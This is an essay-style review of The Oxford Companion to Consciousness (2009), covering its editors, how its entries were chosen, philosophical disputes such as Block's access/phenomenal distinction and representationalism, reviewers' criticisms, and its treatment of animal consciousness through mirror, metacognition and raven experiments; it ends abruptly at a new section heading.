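# The Oxford Companion to Consciousness (2009), edited by Tim Bayne, Axel Cleeremans and Patrick Wilken

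## What is the Companion, and why was it made?

*The Oxford Companion to Consciousness* is a one-volume encyclopedia of the philosophy and science of consciousness. Its editors were the philosopher Tim Bayne, the psychologist Axel Cleeremans and the vision scientist Patrick Wilken. The Portobello Bookshop's page for *The Oxford Companion to Consciousness* gives 4 June 2009 as the day Oxford University Press published the hardback. The Companion has xv + 672 pages and about 250 short entries, each signed by its author, in alphabetical order from "access consciousness" to "zombies". (Zombies, in philosophy, are imagined creatures that behave exactly as people do and have no experience at all.)

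According to the jacket text in the UAM Iztapalapa library's record of the *Oxford companion to consciousness*, the book was "five years in the making" and the publisher intended it for everyone from beginning students to professional researchers. Oxford also put the book online and issued a paperback in 2014. The Holy Cross library lists the online version, *The Oxford companion to consciousness*, in the Oxford Reference Online Premium series.

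The publisher's description of *The Oxford Companion to Consciousness*, reprinted by the Norwegian bookseller Akademika, opens with questions about how the brain's activity produces experience, whether animals are conscious, why consciousness evolved and whether anyone can measure it. The publisher argued that philosophers, neuroscientists and psychologists would have to answer these together. That is a fair reason for a reference book, since the three groups had separate literatures and often used the same words to mean different things, especially "conscious".

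### Phenomenal and access consciousness

The philosopher Ned Block made the most influential attempt to separate the meanings of that word. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), he called consciousness a "mongrel concept" and distinguished two kinds. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, or what it is like to be in a given state. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning and for rationally guiding speech and action.

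The philosopher Daniel Stoljar quotes Block's full definition of access consciousness at the start of *In Praise of Poise*. By this definition, a state is access conscious if being in it makes its content available for use as a premise in reasoning, for the rational control of action, and for the rational control of speech. The person need not actually be using the content. Block did not treat the speech condition as essential, because he wanted to count chimpanzees, and much simpler animals, as access conscious.

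In one of Block's examples, a woman is deep in conversation while a pneumatic drill runs in the street. At some point she notices the noise and realises that it has been going on for a while. From then on she has access to it, because she can complain about it, shut the window or conclude that someone is digging up the road. On Block's reading, she was already experiencing the sound before she had access to it. A sceptic can reply that she had no experience of the drill until she noticed it, and that her memory later supplied the impression that she had heard it all along. Asking her will not show who is right, because she can only report what she has access to.

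That difficulty is tolerable with adults who can talk, since experience and report presumably go together in most cases, but it becomes serious with beings that cannot report. Block's *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* sets out a seemingly obvious method, which is to find the kind of brain state involved when people are confident about their experience and nobody has reason to doubt them, and then look for the same kind of state where no report is possible. To use this method, researchers must decide whether the brain's machinery for reporting is part of that kind of state. If they include it, then anything without that machinery has no experience, more or less by definition. They need evidence to leave it out, but their evidence consists of reports.

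Block was asking about sealed-off processes inside a human brain, but much the same puzzle arises for a newborn, a raven or a patient who cannot move. A raven's behaviour may be good evidence of access and still leave open whether it has experiences. An engineer could build a machine that produces fluent reports without anyone agreeing that there is experience behind them. So the question of which beings are conscious, which philosophers call the distribution question, has to specify the sense of "conscious".

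In the encyclopedia article *Consciousness, Philosophical Issues about*, Block described another sense of "consciousness", which he called reflexive consciousness. He imagined two infants who are both in pain, only one of whom has a thought about the pain. Both have phenomenal consciousness, but only the one with the thought has reflexive consciousness. A researcher who tested for that kind of thought would miss the other infant's pain.

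### The field and the editors

When Block published his paper, the people who cared about such distinctions had only just begun to organise. In 1993 Wilken and Kevin Korb, of Monash University in Melbourne, started *Psyche*, an electronic journal with refereed papers and a lively discussion list. (The Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, or ASSC, gives the year as 1992 in its *About Us* history.) The first Tucson conference, *Toward a Science of Consciousness*, was held in Arizona in 1994. Wilken went, and afterwards promoted the idea of a professional society with its own meetings. This became the ASSC, which dates its founding to 1994. Its first executive board, in 1996, included Wilken and the philosophers David Chalmers and Thomas Metzinger.

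The society held its first full conference in June 1997 at the Claremont Colleges, near Los Angeles. It was smaller and less eclectic than Tucson. In the call for papers, *First Annual conference for the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness*, Wilken (1997) gave the theme as implicit cognition, meaning what people perceive, learn or remember without being aware of it. A standard case is blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond correctly to things they say they cannot see. Such cases attract researchers because comparing the same task performed with and without awareness may show what awareness adds. Wilken also included "criteria for the ascription of consciousness", well down his list of topics, so a version of the distribution question was on the agenda from the start.

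Cleeremans was also at Claremont, where he presented work with the psychologist Luis Jiménez. His subject was implicit cognition. According to his *Vita* (Cleeremans, 2019), he took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 1991 under James McClelland, a pioneer of neural network models of the mind. His doctoral work was a network model of how people learn the structure of sequences without trying to. He then returned to the Université Libre de Bruxelles, where he developed the view that consciousness comes in degrees, which depend on how strong, stable and distinct the brain's representations are. He organised the ASSC's fourth meeting, in Brussels in 2000, and edited the book that came out of it. By 2009 he was chairing a European research network on consciousness and co-leading a €2.1 million European Commission project called "Measuring Consciousness".

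Wilken researched visual short-term memory. He finished his doctorate at Melbourne in 2001, then worked at the California Institute of Technology with Christof Koch, one of the founders of the search for the brain basis of consciousness, and later in Magdeburg. He and Wei Ji Ma argued that this memory is limited by noise in the brain's representations, which grows as the scene becomes more complex, rather than by a fixed number of items. But his larger role was as an organiser. He took over from Chalmers as chair of the ASSC in 2002 and later became its first executive director. He left the directorship and the board in 2007 to avoid a conflict of interest when he became an editor at the journal publisher Cell Press.

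In 2002 Wilken also handed the executive editorship of *Psyche* to Bayne, although the ASSC lists Wilken as its editor until 2004. Bayne was the newest to the profession of the three, having received his doctorate from the University of Arizona in 2003. According to the Portobello Bookshop's notes on the editors, in 2009 he was a lecturer in the philosophy of mind at Oxford who worked on delusions, the experience of agency and the unity of consciousness (the question of why a person's experiences at one time seem to form a single whole). He and Cleeremans later worked on tests for consciousness.

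So the three already knew one another's field as insiders and had the society's contacts, which mattered a good deal because the book needed a couple of hundred contributors.

### How the editors chose the topics

According to the philosopher Gary Bartlett's review of *The Oxford Companion to Consciousness*, the editors acknowledged a debt to *The Oxford Companion to the Mind*, the large and idiosyncratic volume edited by the psychologist Richard Gregory. They also used an analysis of a decade of ASSC meeting reports to help choose their topics.

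Gregory's book was a precedent for the form. It is a single alphabetical volume on a subject that spans several disciplines, with over 900 entries by more than 300 scholars, according to WLU library's page for the *Oxford Companion to the Mind*. The second edition appeared in 2004 with a new "mini symposium" on consciousness, according to Holy Cross library's *The Oxford companion to the mind*. If the Companion really took five years, work on it began at about the same time. The publisher may well have decided that consciousness now needed its own book, though that is a guess from the dates.

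The ASSC had held eight annual meetings by the end of 2004, and the tenth took place in Oxford in June 2006. So either the editors did, or at least finished, their analysis of the meeting reports well into the project, or they were counting the decade loosely.

The ASSC's *10th Gathering* (2006), the booklet for the Oxford meeting, gives a good idea of what such an analysis would pick up. The parallel sessions had headings such as implicit processes, capacity limits, clinical insights and the self. Their 36 talks covered topics including blindsight, change blindness (the failure to notice large changes in a scene), the rubber hand illusion and brain activity in unresponsive patients. An editor who went through ten such booklets would have a sound list of what consciousness researchers were working on, including methods and disorders that a philosopher working alone might not think of.

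Animals and machines were minor topics at the conference. Of the eight tutorials, one was on machine models of consciousness and another on a scientific framework for studying animal consciousness. The psychologist J. David Smith gave a keynote lecture on how humans and other animals monitor their own uncertainty. But only one of the 36 talks had animals in its title, and none had machines. The engineer Igor Aleksander presented a poster arguing that the physical grounding of Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness is ambiguous. A simple count of topics would mostly miss this kind of challenge from outside psychology.

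A count like this has other weaknesses. In the early years the organisers set a theme for each meeting, so a topic could be frequent in the record because a committee had picked it. The themes were implicit cognition in 1997, the neural correlates of consciousness (the brain states that go along with particular experiences) in 1998, and the self in 1999. Duke University's *Duke to host international conference on consciousness* (2001) announced that year's theme as the contents of consciousness. Later the society invited proposals from its members, but in 2005 the organisers chose three symposia on issues that earlier meetings had touched on only in passing, as they explained in the ASSC's welcome to its ninth meeting, so their choice favoured new topics over representative ones.

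The record the editors analysed also partly reflected their own choices. All three sat on the eight-member programme committee for the 2006 meeting, and Oxford University Press was one of its four sponsors. However, most of the programme came from members' submissions, and this kind of overlap is unsurprising in a small field, where only so many people are willing to run things.

The larger gap is probably the people who never attended the ASSC's meetings. Researchers on animal behaviour and engineers building robots had their own conferences, and the more speculative wing of consciousness studies had the Tucson conferences. When the editors chose the ASSC's records over Tucson's, they were also deciding what kind of subject this is, and they seem to have been comfortable with that. In the preface, as Bartlett quotes it, they wrote that a full understanding of consciousness "will be reached—if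 at all—only with the methods of science".

The method also favours earlier research. Cleeremans and colleagues (2025) describe a field gradually moving from searching for neural correlates to testing rival theories. A topic list taken from the society's first decade would mostly cover the earlier phase.

The meeting reports cannot have been the only source. Bartlett mentions entries on the pineal gland, wine and the *Star Trek* character Spock, and suspects that the editors enjoyed the unexpected ones. Those entries seem more like Gregory's influence.

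### Short entries and long chapters

Two large overviews of consciousness research were published in 2007, two years before the Oxford Companion: *The Blackwell Companion to Consciousness*, edited by Max Velmans and Susan Schneider, and *The Cambridge Handbook of Consciousness*, edited by Philip David Zelazo, Morris Moscovitch and Evan Thompson. Each consists of several dozen full-length review essays on central topics. The Oxford Companion's editors chose to include many more entries and keep them much shorter, which let them also cover a wide range of peripheral subjects.

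A long chapter gives its author room to describe experiments properly and answer objections, so it is better for someone learning an area from the beginning. Short entries are better for looking something up. A psychologist who meets the word "zombie" in a philosophy paper needs a page or two and a reading list, and would otherwise have to guess which forty-page chapter contains them. However, as Bartlett notes, short entries are so brief that their authors have to sketch experiments and arguments, and the reader sometimes wants more.

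A closer competitor was the two-volume *Encyclopedia of Consciousness*, also alphabetical, which Elsevier published in the same year. Its editor was William Banks, the psychologist who had organised the Claremont meeting with Wilken and Metzinger. According to the blurb that Gale carries for it, the field had "no recognized entry point" and no comprehensive summary. That was an exaggeration, since the two 2007 volumes were already out, although neither was designed for looking up terms. Banks also recruited contributors from the same circle. According to the contents list in Emmanuel library's *Encyclopedia of consciousness*, the article on animal consciousness was by David Edelman, who had taught the tutorial on that subject at Oxford in 2006 with the neuroscientist Anil Seth.

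## What does the Companion contain, and how reliable is it?

In his review of *The Oxford Companion to Consciousness*, Gary Bartlett counted 244 entries, while the publisher claims "over 250". The difference may be entries that are only cross-references, such as "feedback, neural", which points to "re-entrant processing". Bartlett classed 69 entries as mainly philosophical and another 18 or so as partly philosophical. The remaining 157 or so, just under two-thirds, are squarely scientific. He estimated the average entry at around 2,000 words and the whole book at 600,000 or more. These estimates are slightly inconsistent, and the average is probably nearer 2,500 words.

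Some of the scientific entries set out theories, such as global workspace theory and information integration theory. Others cover phenomena that may be related to consciousness, such as déjà vu, or disorders such as agnosia, in which a person can see an object but not recognise it. Many more describe methods. Magnetoencephalography, for example, records the faint magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Signal detection theory is a statistical method for measuring how well people can detect a faint stimulus separately from how sure they want to be before they report it. This is useful in a field that relies heavily on reports, because a person who denies seeing a dim light may have seen nothing or may just be cautious.

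The mixed group includes the philosopher William Hirstein's entry on confabulation, in which people sincerely give false accounts of what they did or why. Bartlett admired how the entry combined philosophical analysis with experimental findings. He also noticed that some entries barely mention consciousness, and supposed that the editors expected readers to see the relevance themselves.

### Two entries on one topic

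Ten topics have both a philosophical and a scientific entry: action, colour, dreaming, emotion, imagery, musical experience, orgasm, pain, the self and temporality (the experience of time). Orgasm, the oddest choice, shows quite well why two entries might be worth having. Bayne wrote the philosophical entry on it.

Philosophers bring up orgasm because of a theory called representationalism. Aydede (2023), in *Is Pain Representational?*, defines the strong version as the view that what an experience represents fully determines what it is like to have it. When someone sees a ripe tomato, the experience represents something red and round, and on this view there is nothing more to how the experience feels. The theory is attractive because anyone who could also explain representation in physical terms would then have explained experience in physical terms. But a single experience that feels like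 something and represents nothing would refute the theory, as would two experiences that represent the same thing and feel different.

In *Global intentionalism and bodily sensations*, the philosopher Jeff Speaks (2009) went through Block's argument that orgasm is a problem for representationalism. Block challenged representationalists to say what an orgasm represents. It isn't enough to answer that there is an orgasm, since anyone can understand that sentence without feeling anything like one. The representationalist Michael Tye had offered a fuller answer, roughly that something very pleasing is happening "down there" and that the pleasingness rises and falls. Block replied that he could have an experience representing all of that about his partner, and it would be nothing like having the orgasm himself. A representationalist can add that the two experiences assign the pleasure to different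 people. Block thought this difference was too slight to explain why the experiences feel so different, and pointed out that in the heat of the moment a person might get wrong whose orgasm it was.

Speaks sympathised with Block but found the argument hard to state exactly. The point about understanding a sentence works only against people who think a belief and a sensation with the same content must feel the same. A more cautious representationalist compares only experiences within a single sense, and can say that people perceive a partner's orgasm by sight, hearing and touch, and their own from the inside. Speaks also asked why a small difference in content could not make a big difference in feeling, and why the difference between oneself and someone else should count as small. That last doubt seems justified. Seeing a car about to hit oneself feels very different from seeing one about to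 hit a stranger, though these experiences also differ mainly in who is in the way.

Representationalists also support their view by pointing out that people feel orgasms, like pains and itches, in a particular part of the body, which is easy to explain if the sensation represents something happening there.

The dispute continues. In 2023 Aydede argued that sight gives people concepts such as "red", which they apply directly to the things they see, and that pain gives them nothing similar. If it did, people who reported a pain in the toe would be attributing a physical disturbance to the toe, and they would withdraw the claim on learning that the toe was fine. He and Adam Shriver have collected nearly 300 questionnaire responses from pain scientists and health professionals, and found no evidence that they equate a pain with a bodily disturbance. Aydede thinks the same goes for itches and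 orgasms. The survey is decent evidence about what these people mean by "pain". But it counts against representationalism only if an experience must supply concepts of this kind to represent anything, and Aydede did not attempt a full defence of that premise.

The scientists Komisaruk, Beyer and Whipple (2008), in *Orgasm*, described orgasm as a brief event that combines cognitive, emotional, bodily and neural processes. They cited research from 1976 in which women's and men's descriptions of the basic feeling were indistinguishable, despite differences in their bodies and in some of the neural events. If the experience is the same, a representationalist needs to find something that it represents in both sexes, and Tye's "something very pleasing" fits both partly because it is so vague. Alternatively, the descriptions may be too coarse to pick up real differences. The Swedish philosopher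 Kristoffer Ahlström (2006), in *På vad pekar en orgasm?*, had already suggested that recent psychological research meant that orgasm could potentially refute one of the most popular theories of consciousness.

Bartlett said one might have expected the editors to put the philosophical material under "representationalism". He also wished they had paired more topics.

### "Only with the methods of science"

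The editors linked the book's scientific bias to their view, quoted earlier, that a full understanding of consciousness will come, if at all, "only with the methods of science". Read literally, this means that science is necessary for a full understanding but may not be sufficient.

There is a strong case that empirical research is necessary. Nobody could have discovered blindsight by reflection alone. Philosophers have also changed their minds because of experiments. According to Oxford Bibliographies (2015), philosophical interest in pain grew along with pain science, which began to expand rapidly in the 1960s, and the new findings prompted philosophers to revisit their assumptions.

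Philosophers are more likely to object to the idea that science could answer every question relevant to consciousness. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel later edited a handbook of 31 papers for the same publisher. According to Daily Philosophy's *The Oxford Handbook of the Philosophy of Consciousness*, it grew out of a concern that science cannot answer them all and that philosophers must answer the rest. Aydede's argument about pain is a small example, since a questionnaire can show whether clinicians equate pain with tissue damage but not what it takes for an experience to represent something. Block's problem about reports is a bigger one, because researchers have to decide what counts as evidence of experience before they can collect any.

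A defender of the editors could answer that such questions tend to get settled along with the theories they belong to. People once argued about whether living things need a special vital force, and they stopped once biologists could explain what living things do. The disagreement is then about whether experience is like life in this respect. Many philosophers think that an account of everything a brain does would still leave out what it is like to have one.

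The editors were less strict about philosophy in practice than in their preface. By Bartlett's count, more than a third of the entries are wholly or partly philosophical.

### Experts on their own theories

Most contributors wrote a single entry, and some shared one, as Tzelgov and Pinku (2010) did with *cognitive control and consciousness*. Bayne wrote 12, many of them fairly short, including those on the pineal gland, where Descartes located the seat of the soul, and on homunculi, the imaginary little people inside the head who look at what the senses deliver. As an editor, he seems to have written them to fill gaps.

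Several theorists described their own ideas. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote about heterophenomenology, his method of treating what people say about their experience as data on how things seem to them, without assuming that they are right. The neuroscientist Semir Zeki wrote about microconsciousness, his theory that the brain produces separate small consciousnesses, for example of colour and of motion. Bartlett did not object to this, since the person who came up with a view is usually the best person to describe it. Readers who look up "microconsciousness" also presumably expect an account by someone who accepts the theory.

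Bartlett objected when an author did the same thing in an entry meant as a general survey. His clearest example is the scientific entry on imagery, by the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn and two collaborators. Researchers have argued for decades about what happens when people picture something in their minds. On the pictorial account, which Kosslyn championed, the brain uses representations laid out somewhat like pictures. On the descriptive account, it uses something more like sentences, and the impression of looking at an inner picture is misleading. According to Bartlett, the entry defends the pictorial account from start to finish and never mentions Zenon Pylyshyn, its most prominent critic.

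This is a serious fault in a reference book, and it was easy to avoid. The spring 2008 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* lists six works by Pylyshyn among the critics of picture theory and three by Kosslyn among its defenders. Its author seems to side with the critics but still names both sides. The Companion's entry has a partial excuse. The University of Plymouth's research pages list an entry by Ganis and Kosslyn (2009) under *Imagery, neurobiological approaches*, and if that was the brief, they may have thought their job was to cover the brain research and leave the wider argument to others. Bartlett found the philosophical entry on imagery more balanced, so a reader who looks up both will learn that there is a dispute.

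Bartlett's other example is "philosophy and the study of consciousness", one of the longest entries in the book, which the philosopher David Rosenthal built around a defence of his own higher-order thought theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, such theories hold that conscious mental states differ from unconscious ones because another mental state represents them. In Rosenthal's version, that other state is a thought. Block counted the pains of both his infants as conscious experiences, but on Rosenthal's theory only the infant who has a thought about its pain is consciously in pain.

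Bartlett called this "a bit unfortunate" but credited Rosenthal with covering plenty of ground. That judgment may be too kind, because newcomers are quite likely to start with an entry that has such a general title, and they are the readers least able to tell survey from advocacy. The entry is signed, but that helps only readers who already know Rosenthal's views.

A contributor with strong views can still write a fair entry. Murat Aydede's *Pain, Philosophical Aspects of* (2006), a draft of his entry for the Companion, starts with a puzzle. People talk about a pain as if it were in the knee, but they also think of pain as an experience, and experiences aren't the sort of thing that can be in a knee. If pain were just damaged tissue, someone with phantom limb pain would have no pain, and a patient under a perfect local anaesthetic would be in pain without feeling it.

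Aydede then went through the possible responses. Some philosophers take "a pain in my knee" literally and identify the pain with the damage, which clashes with common sense. Others also take it literally but say the pain is a non-physical object or quality. That would explain why nobody can be wrong about their own pain, but it makes feeling pain quite unlike ordinary perception, in which mistakes are possible. A third group, which includes most representationalists, reads the sentence as a report of how the knee seems. They have to explain why people care so much more about the experience than about the knee. Their usual answer is that pain hurts, but Aydede questioned whether this defends their view or abandons it. His doubt points towards the position he defended in 2023, though he set out the representationalist view fairly before questioning it.

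Nobody seems to have counted how many of the surveys are closer to Aydede's than to Kosslyn's. Bartlett wrote only that "some" had the problem.

### Looking things up

The Companion has no index, which Bartlett found puzzling and which is an odd omission for a reference book. A reader who wants every passage on Dennett has to guess which entries might mention him. The entry on smell is under "olfaction", with no cross-reference from "smell". Headings are also hard to predict, since neural feedback is under F but cognitive feelings are under C. Many entries do refer to related ones, which helps readers who have already found the right area. *The Blackwell Companion to Consciousness* has separate name and subject indexes, though its long chapters arguably made them less necessary. Readers with access to the Companion's online version can search the text, so the lack of an index will hardly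 affect them.

The publisher promised, in a description that East Tennessee State University's library reproduces, that each entry would be accessible to the general reader. But Bartlett found most entries dense and often technical. He thought the book unsuitable for people new to cognitive science, although he called it a goldmine for graduate students and researchers. Aydede's draft supports his view. In 2,942 words, including the references, the reader has to learn the difference between an "external objectualist", an "internal objectualist" and an "experientialist", though a patient beginner could follow it, probably on the second reading.

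The draft is dated October 2006, more than two and a half years before the book came out. Aydede may have revised it, and a philosophical puzzle about pain does not become outdated quickly. An entry on brain imaging written at the same time would have become outdated sooner, so it helps to check the latest date in an entry's bibliography before relying on the entry.

The smaller faults are to be expected in a book of this size. Bartlett thought the editing very good overall, but he noticed typographical errors every few pages, mostly harmless, and a missing figure in the entry on iconic memory (the very brief memory of what one has just seen).

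### What reviewers made of it

Bartlett called the Companion the most comprehensive book of its kind then available, and thought that every consciousness researcher and every college library should own a copy. The bookseller Akademika quotes a sentence from a review in the American Psychological Association's *PsycCRITIQUES* that praises the editors for an up-to-date survey of data, concepts, theories and methods, but booksellers choose such sentences to sell books. A book-exhibit listing for the Companion also has "Choice OAT" under reviews and awards, which presumably means that *Choice*, the American review magazine for academic libraries, named it an Outstanding Academic Title.

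Almost all the detailed criticism comes from one philosopher, Bartlett, though most of the book is science. He could judge whether the scientific entries were clear and whether they left out a famous opponent, but he did not report checking their experiments and figures against the original papers.

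## How did the Companion treat animal consciousness, and what has changed since?

The Companion has five entries on animals: an overview, one each on dolphins, great apes and ravens, and one on metacognition (the monitoring of one's own knowledge, memory or certainty). The overview, *animal consciousness*, is by the ethologists Gordon Burghardt and Marc Bekoff, who study natural behaviour from an evolutionary point of view.

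Burghardt and Bekoff organised the subject around five questions: what consciousness is and how many kinds there are; how anyone can tell whether another species is conscious; which species have which kinds; what their experiences are like; and how and why consciousness evolved. They referred readers to an earlier chapter for this list, which Bekoff had written with the philosopher Colin Allen for the rival *Blackwell Companion to Consciousness*. A later author who uses these questions may therefore not have taken them from the Oxford book.

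Burghardt and Bekoff assumed that if people are conscious, related species probably have something similar, just as they have similar bones and brains. That assumption is sensible for close relatives, but it doesn't establish where consciousness began, and the proposals they surveyed differ widely. Bernard Baars put its origin in early mammals and thought birds were probably conscious too. Michel Cabanac put it between amphibians and reptiles, partly because stressed reptiles seek out warmth (a kind of emotional fever) and amphibians do not. Burghardt and Bekoff wanted more species tested before accepting Cabanac's proposal.

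They also wanted researchers to imagine themselves in the animal's place, but carefully, because people see minds even in things that have none, such as a "violent" storm. Burghardt proposed what he called critical anthropomorphism, which combines this kind of imagination with knowledge of a species' senses, brain and way of life, and uses the result only to form testable hypotheses. Someone who expects pain to come with screams or whines, for example, will miss it in an animal that shows distress in another way. Testing these hypotheses is difficult because researchers still have to agree on what would count as a sign of experience.

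Burghardt and Bekoff objected to ranking species on a single scale, with chimpanzees above monkeys, monkeys above dogs and dogs above rats. They thought this conflicted with modern evolutionary theory and with evidence that brains consist of partly separate systems, so that an animal may be good at one thing and poor at another. They also complained that most writers discuss only the famous feats of a few species, such as dolphins, birds and apes, though the Companion's next three entries are on dolphins, great apes and ravens.

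### The mirror test

The psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced the mirror test in 1970. He let chimpanzees get used to a mirror, marked their foreheads while they were under anaesthetic, and checked whether they used the mirror to find the mark.

In *animal consciousness: dolphins*, Louis Herman described how Diana Reiss and Lori Marino adapted the mirror test in 2001. They marked two dolphins with black ink in places that the animals could see only in a mirror. On other occasions they made sham marks, using the same motions with a water-filled marker that left no trace. If the dolphins were reacting only to the feel of the pen, they should have inspected themselves equally in both cases. Both spent significantly longer examining themselves after a real mark, and turned to bring the marked spot into view. Earlier dolphin studies had lacked sham marks and had not given the animals enough time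 to get used to mirrors. Herman called the study definitive. The sample was small, but the sham marks addressed the most obvious alternative explanation.

Juan-Carlos Gómez, in *animal consciousness: great apes*, was more guarded about dolphins, and described the result as a partial challenge to the idea that only apes and humans pass the mirror test. Chimpanzees, orangutans and bonobos typically pass, while gorillas mostly fail. He reported that no monkey had passed, even after intensive training, although monkeys can use a mirror to find hidden objects. He thought this sharp divide meant the test detects something close to human self-consciousness, but allowed that it might measure only awareness of one's own body.

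Gómez wrote that methodological objections to the mirror test had "proved unfounded", but J. David Smith, in *animal metacognition and consciousness*, wrote that it had been "beset by methodological concerns". Gómez was answering the suggestion that monkeys fail because eye contact with their reflection upsets them. The monkeys did no better when researchers tilted the mirror to make eye contact impossible. Smith was worried about the animals that pass, because an ape recovering from an anaesthetic may touch its face more as it wakes up, whatever it sees in the mirror. The tilted-mirror result doesn't address that concern, so Gómez's general statement was too strong.

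### Knowing when one does not know

Gómez and Smith both saw tests of metacognition as a more direct way to study awareness of mental states. In Robert Hampton's experiment, as Gómez described it, a rhesus monkey sees a picture and then, after a delay, decides whether to take a memory test. If it picks out the same picture, it gets a food it likes. If it picks the wrong one, it gets nothing and has to wait. If it declines the test, it gets a piece of its ordinary food.

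With delays of slightly over 30 seconds, the monkeys were right about 70% of the time when they had to take the test, and about 85% when they were free to decline and chose to take it. A monkey that declined at random would have scored about 70% on both kinds of trial, so these monkeys were evidently declining when they were likely to fail. The 70% on forced tests should be an average over the trials they would have accepted and those they would have declined. If we assume they declined a third of the trials, the accepted two-thirds contribute about 57 percentage points (two-thirds of 85) and the other third contributes the remaining 13, so accuracy on that third would have been about 40%. If they declined half the trials, it would have been 55%.

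The monkeys also declined much more often, in some cases every time, when the experimenter had shown them no picture. They declined more after longer delays too, but that is weaker evidence, because a monkey could learn to decline after a long wait without consulting its memory.

Josep Call gave apes a more natural problem. He put food in one of several hollow tubes, which the apes could bend down and look through before choosing. When they had seen where the food went, they usually reached straight for the right tube and looked first only about 25% of the time, compared with about 60% when they had not seen. Making them wait five seconds before choosing raised these figures to as much as 50% and 85%. The wait seems to have added about 25 points in both cases, so the apes may have looked partly to pass the time. But not having seen the food hidden added about 35 points with or without the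 wait, which suggests the apes knew when they didn't know where the food was. Sometimes an ape looked only into an empty tube and then correctly chose the other one.

Smith's own experiments gave animals an "uncertain" response that let them skip a trial. In one, monkeys had to classify a box on a screen as dense if it contained exactly 2,950 lit pixels and as sparse if it contained fewer. They skipped most often near the boundary between the two, where they were most likely to be wrong. People given the same task responded very similarly and explained that they had skipped when they weren't sure. A dolphin showed a similar pattern when classifying high and low tones, and it hesitated and wavered before skipping.

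A sceptic can say that the monkeys had learned a third category, "medium", because they benefited from skipping those boxes. Smith agreed that some early studies had this weakness, since the experimenters rewarded the uncertain response directly. But simple conditioning does not explain well why monkeys also used that response in memory tasks, and in new tasks where they got no feedback after each trial and so could not learn which boxes were worth skipping.

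Smith reported that researchers had failed to show the same ability in rats or pigeons, though he warned that better methods might still find it. (One of the papers he cited for this is called *Metacognition in the rat*, which suggests that its authors were more hopeful.)

### Ravens and string

In *animal consciousness: raven*, the biologist Bernd Heinrich proposed a test for consciousness. The animal must do something it doesn't normally do, and do it well on the first attempt, so that neither instinct nor learning explains it.

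Heinrich hung meat from a branch on a metre of string, in front of adult ravens that had never seen string. They pulled up a length, stood on it, reached down for more, and repeated this six to ten times until they had the meat. Some adults found the solution within 30 seconds of touching the string, whereas juveniles tried other methods and took about six minutes. Heinrich suggested that the adults had run through the options in their heads.

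A simpler explanation is that each pull brings the meat visibly closer, which rewards the bird for pulling again. But Heinrich found that other ravens never got the meat, and soon lost interest, when they had to pull a looped string *down* to raise it. If the sight of approaching meat were enough, these birds should have learned too. However, pulling down may be an unnatural movement for ravens, so they may have tried it too rarely to learn that it works.

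### From clever behaviour to experience

None of these results shows by itself that an animal has phenomenal consciousness. Herman was the least careful about this. He reported that a dolphin could repeat its last action on command, or choose a different one, in sequences of four commands, and concluded that it was consciously aware of its recent behaviour. The dolphin clearly remembered what it had done and could use the memory, which shows access consciousness but not phenomenal consciousness.

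Smith was more cautious. In people, the ability to monitor uncertainty goes along with conscious thought, and animals show a similar ability. But he added that animals may not experience everything that people do in such cases, and that people's own monitoring may not always be fully conscious. The last point matters because if people can monitor uncertainty unconsciously, monkeys presumably can too.

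Gómez offered a simpler account of the tubes. A primate about to reach for food needs a target, and if the target is missing it may hold back and search until it finds one, without having to think "I don't know where the food is". This is a bit like an online form that can't be submitted until someone fills in an empty box. Gómez thought even this process might count as a primitive kind of self-awareness, though it is hard to see why it would have to involve any experience.

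Failing a metacognition test also proves little about whether an animal is conscious. Block's infant, who is in pain but has no thought about it, would fail, and so might a pigeon that feels a great deal. On Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory, though, failure would be much stronger evidence that the animal isn't conscious.

Still, the experiments are relevant to experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* compares them to fever as a sign of influenza. A patient can have either one without the other, but a fever is still evidence of flu. How strong the evidence is depends on how closely access and experience go together, which is a philosophical dispute as well as a scientific one. Bartlett regretted in his review that the Companion had no philosophical entry on animals, which could have discussed this dispute.

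### Two declarations

In July 2012, participants at a conference in Cambridge signed *The Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness* (2012), written by the neuroscientist Philip Low and edited by Reiss, Koch, David Edelman and others. The signatories declared that all mammals and birds, and many other creatures, including octopuses, have "the neurological substrates that generate consciousness". Much of their case was that emotion depends heavily on structures below the cortex, which many animals share with people.

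The conclusion went further than the evidence supported, because in 2012 researchers still had not solved Block's problem of separating the brain mechanisms for experience from those for reporting it.

*The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024) is more careful about degrees of confidence. The signatories found "strong scientific support" for conscious experience in other mammals and in birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects. They added that it is irresponsible to ignore such a possibility in decisions that affect the animal. According to Quanta Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare* (2024), the declaration grew out of conversations between the philosophers Jeff Sebo, Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch about how much the science had advanced in 10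 or 15 years. Burghardt was among the first to sign.

The number of signatories rose from 280 to 480 within months, but an opinion piece in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, called the declaration a "broad overstatement" that could harm research. This criticism seems harsh for the second point, since a realistic possibility can be far from probable. It applies better to the headline in Quanta, which presented the possibility as fact.

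Some newer evidence goes beyond anything in the Companion's animal entries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence Concerning Animal Consciousness* describes a 2020 experiment in which Andreas Nieder and colleagues trained crows to report whether they had seen a stimulus. The crows did not know which movement to report with until a second cue appeared, so brain activity before that cue could not simply be preparation to move. Activity in one brain region matched the crows' reports, even when those reports were wrong. This experiment is much closer than string-pulling to how scientists study consciousness in people. But Block's problem applies here too, because the activity may underlie the report rather than the experience.

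In a 2021 study, Robyn Crook injected octopuses in the arm with acid and put them in the chamber they had previously preferred, and they avoided it afterwards. She was testing whether the animal feels bad, whereas most of the experiments in the Companion tested whether it knows something about itself. The case for Cabanac's line between amphibians and reptiles also looks weaker now. There is little relevant evidence on amphibians, but poison dart frogs use map-like spatial memory and show behaviour that resembles play, so Burghardt and Bekoff were right to want more species tested.

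### Fish in front of mirrors

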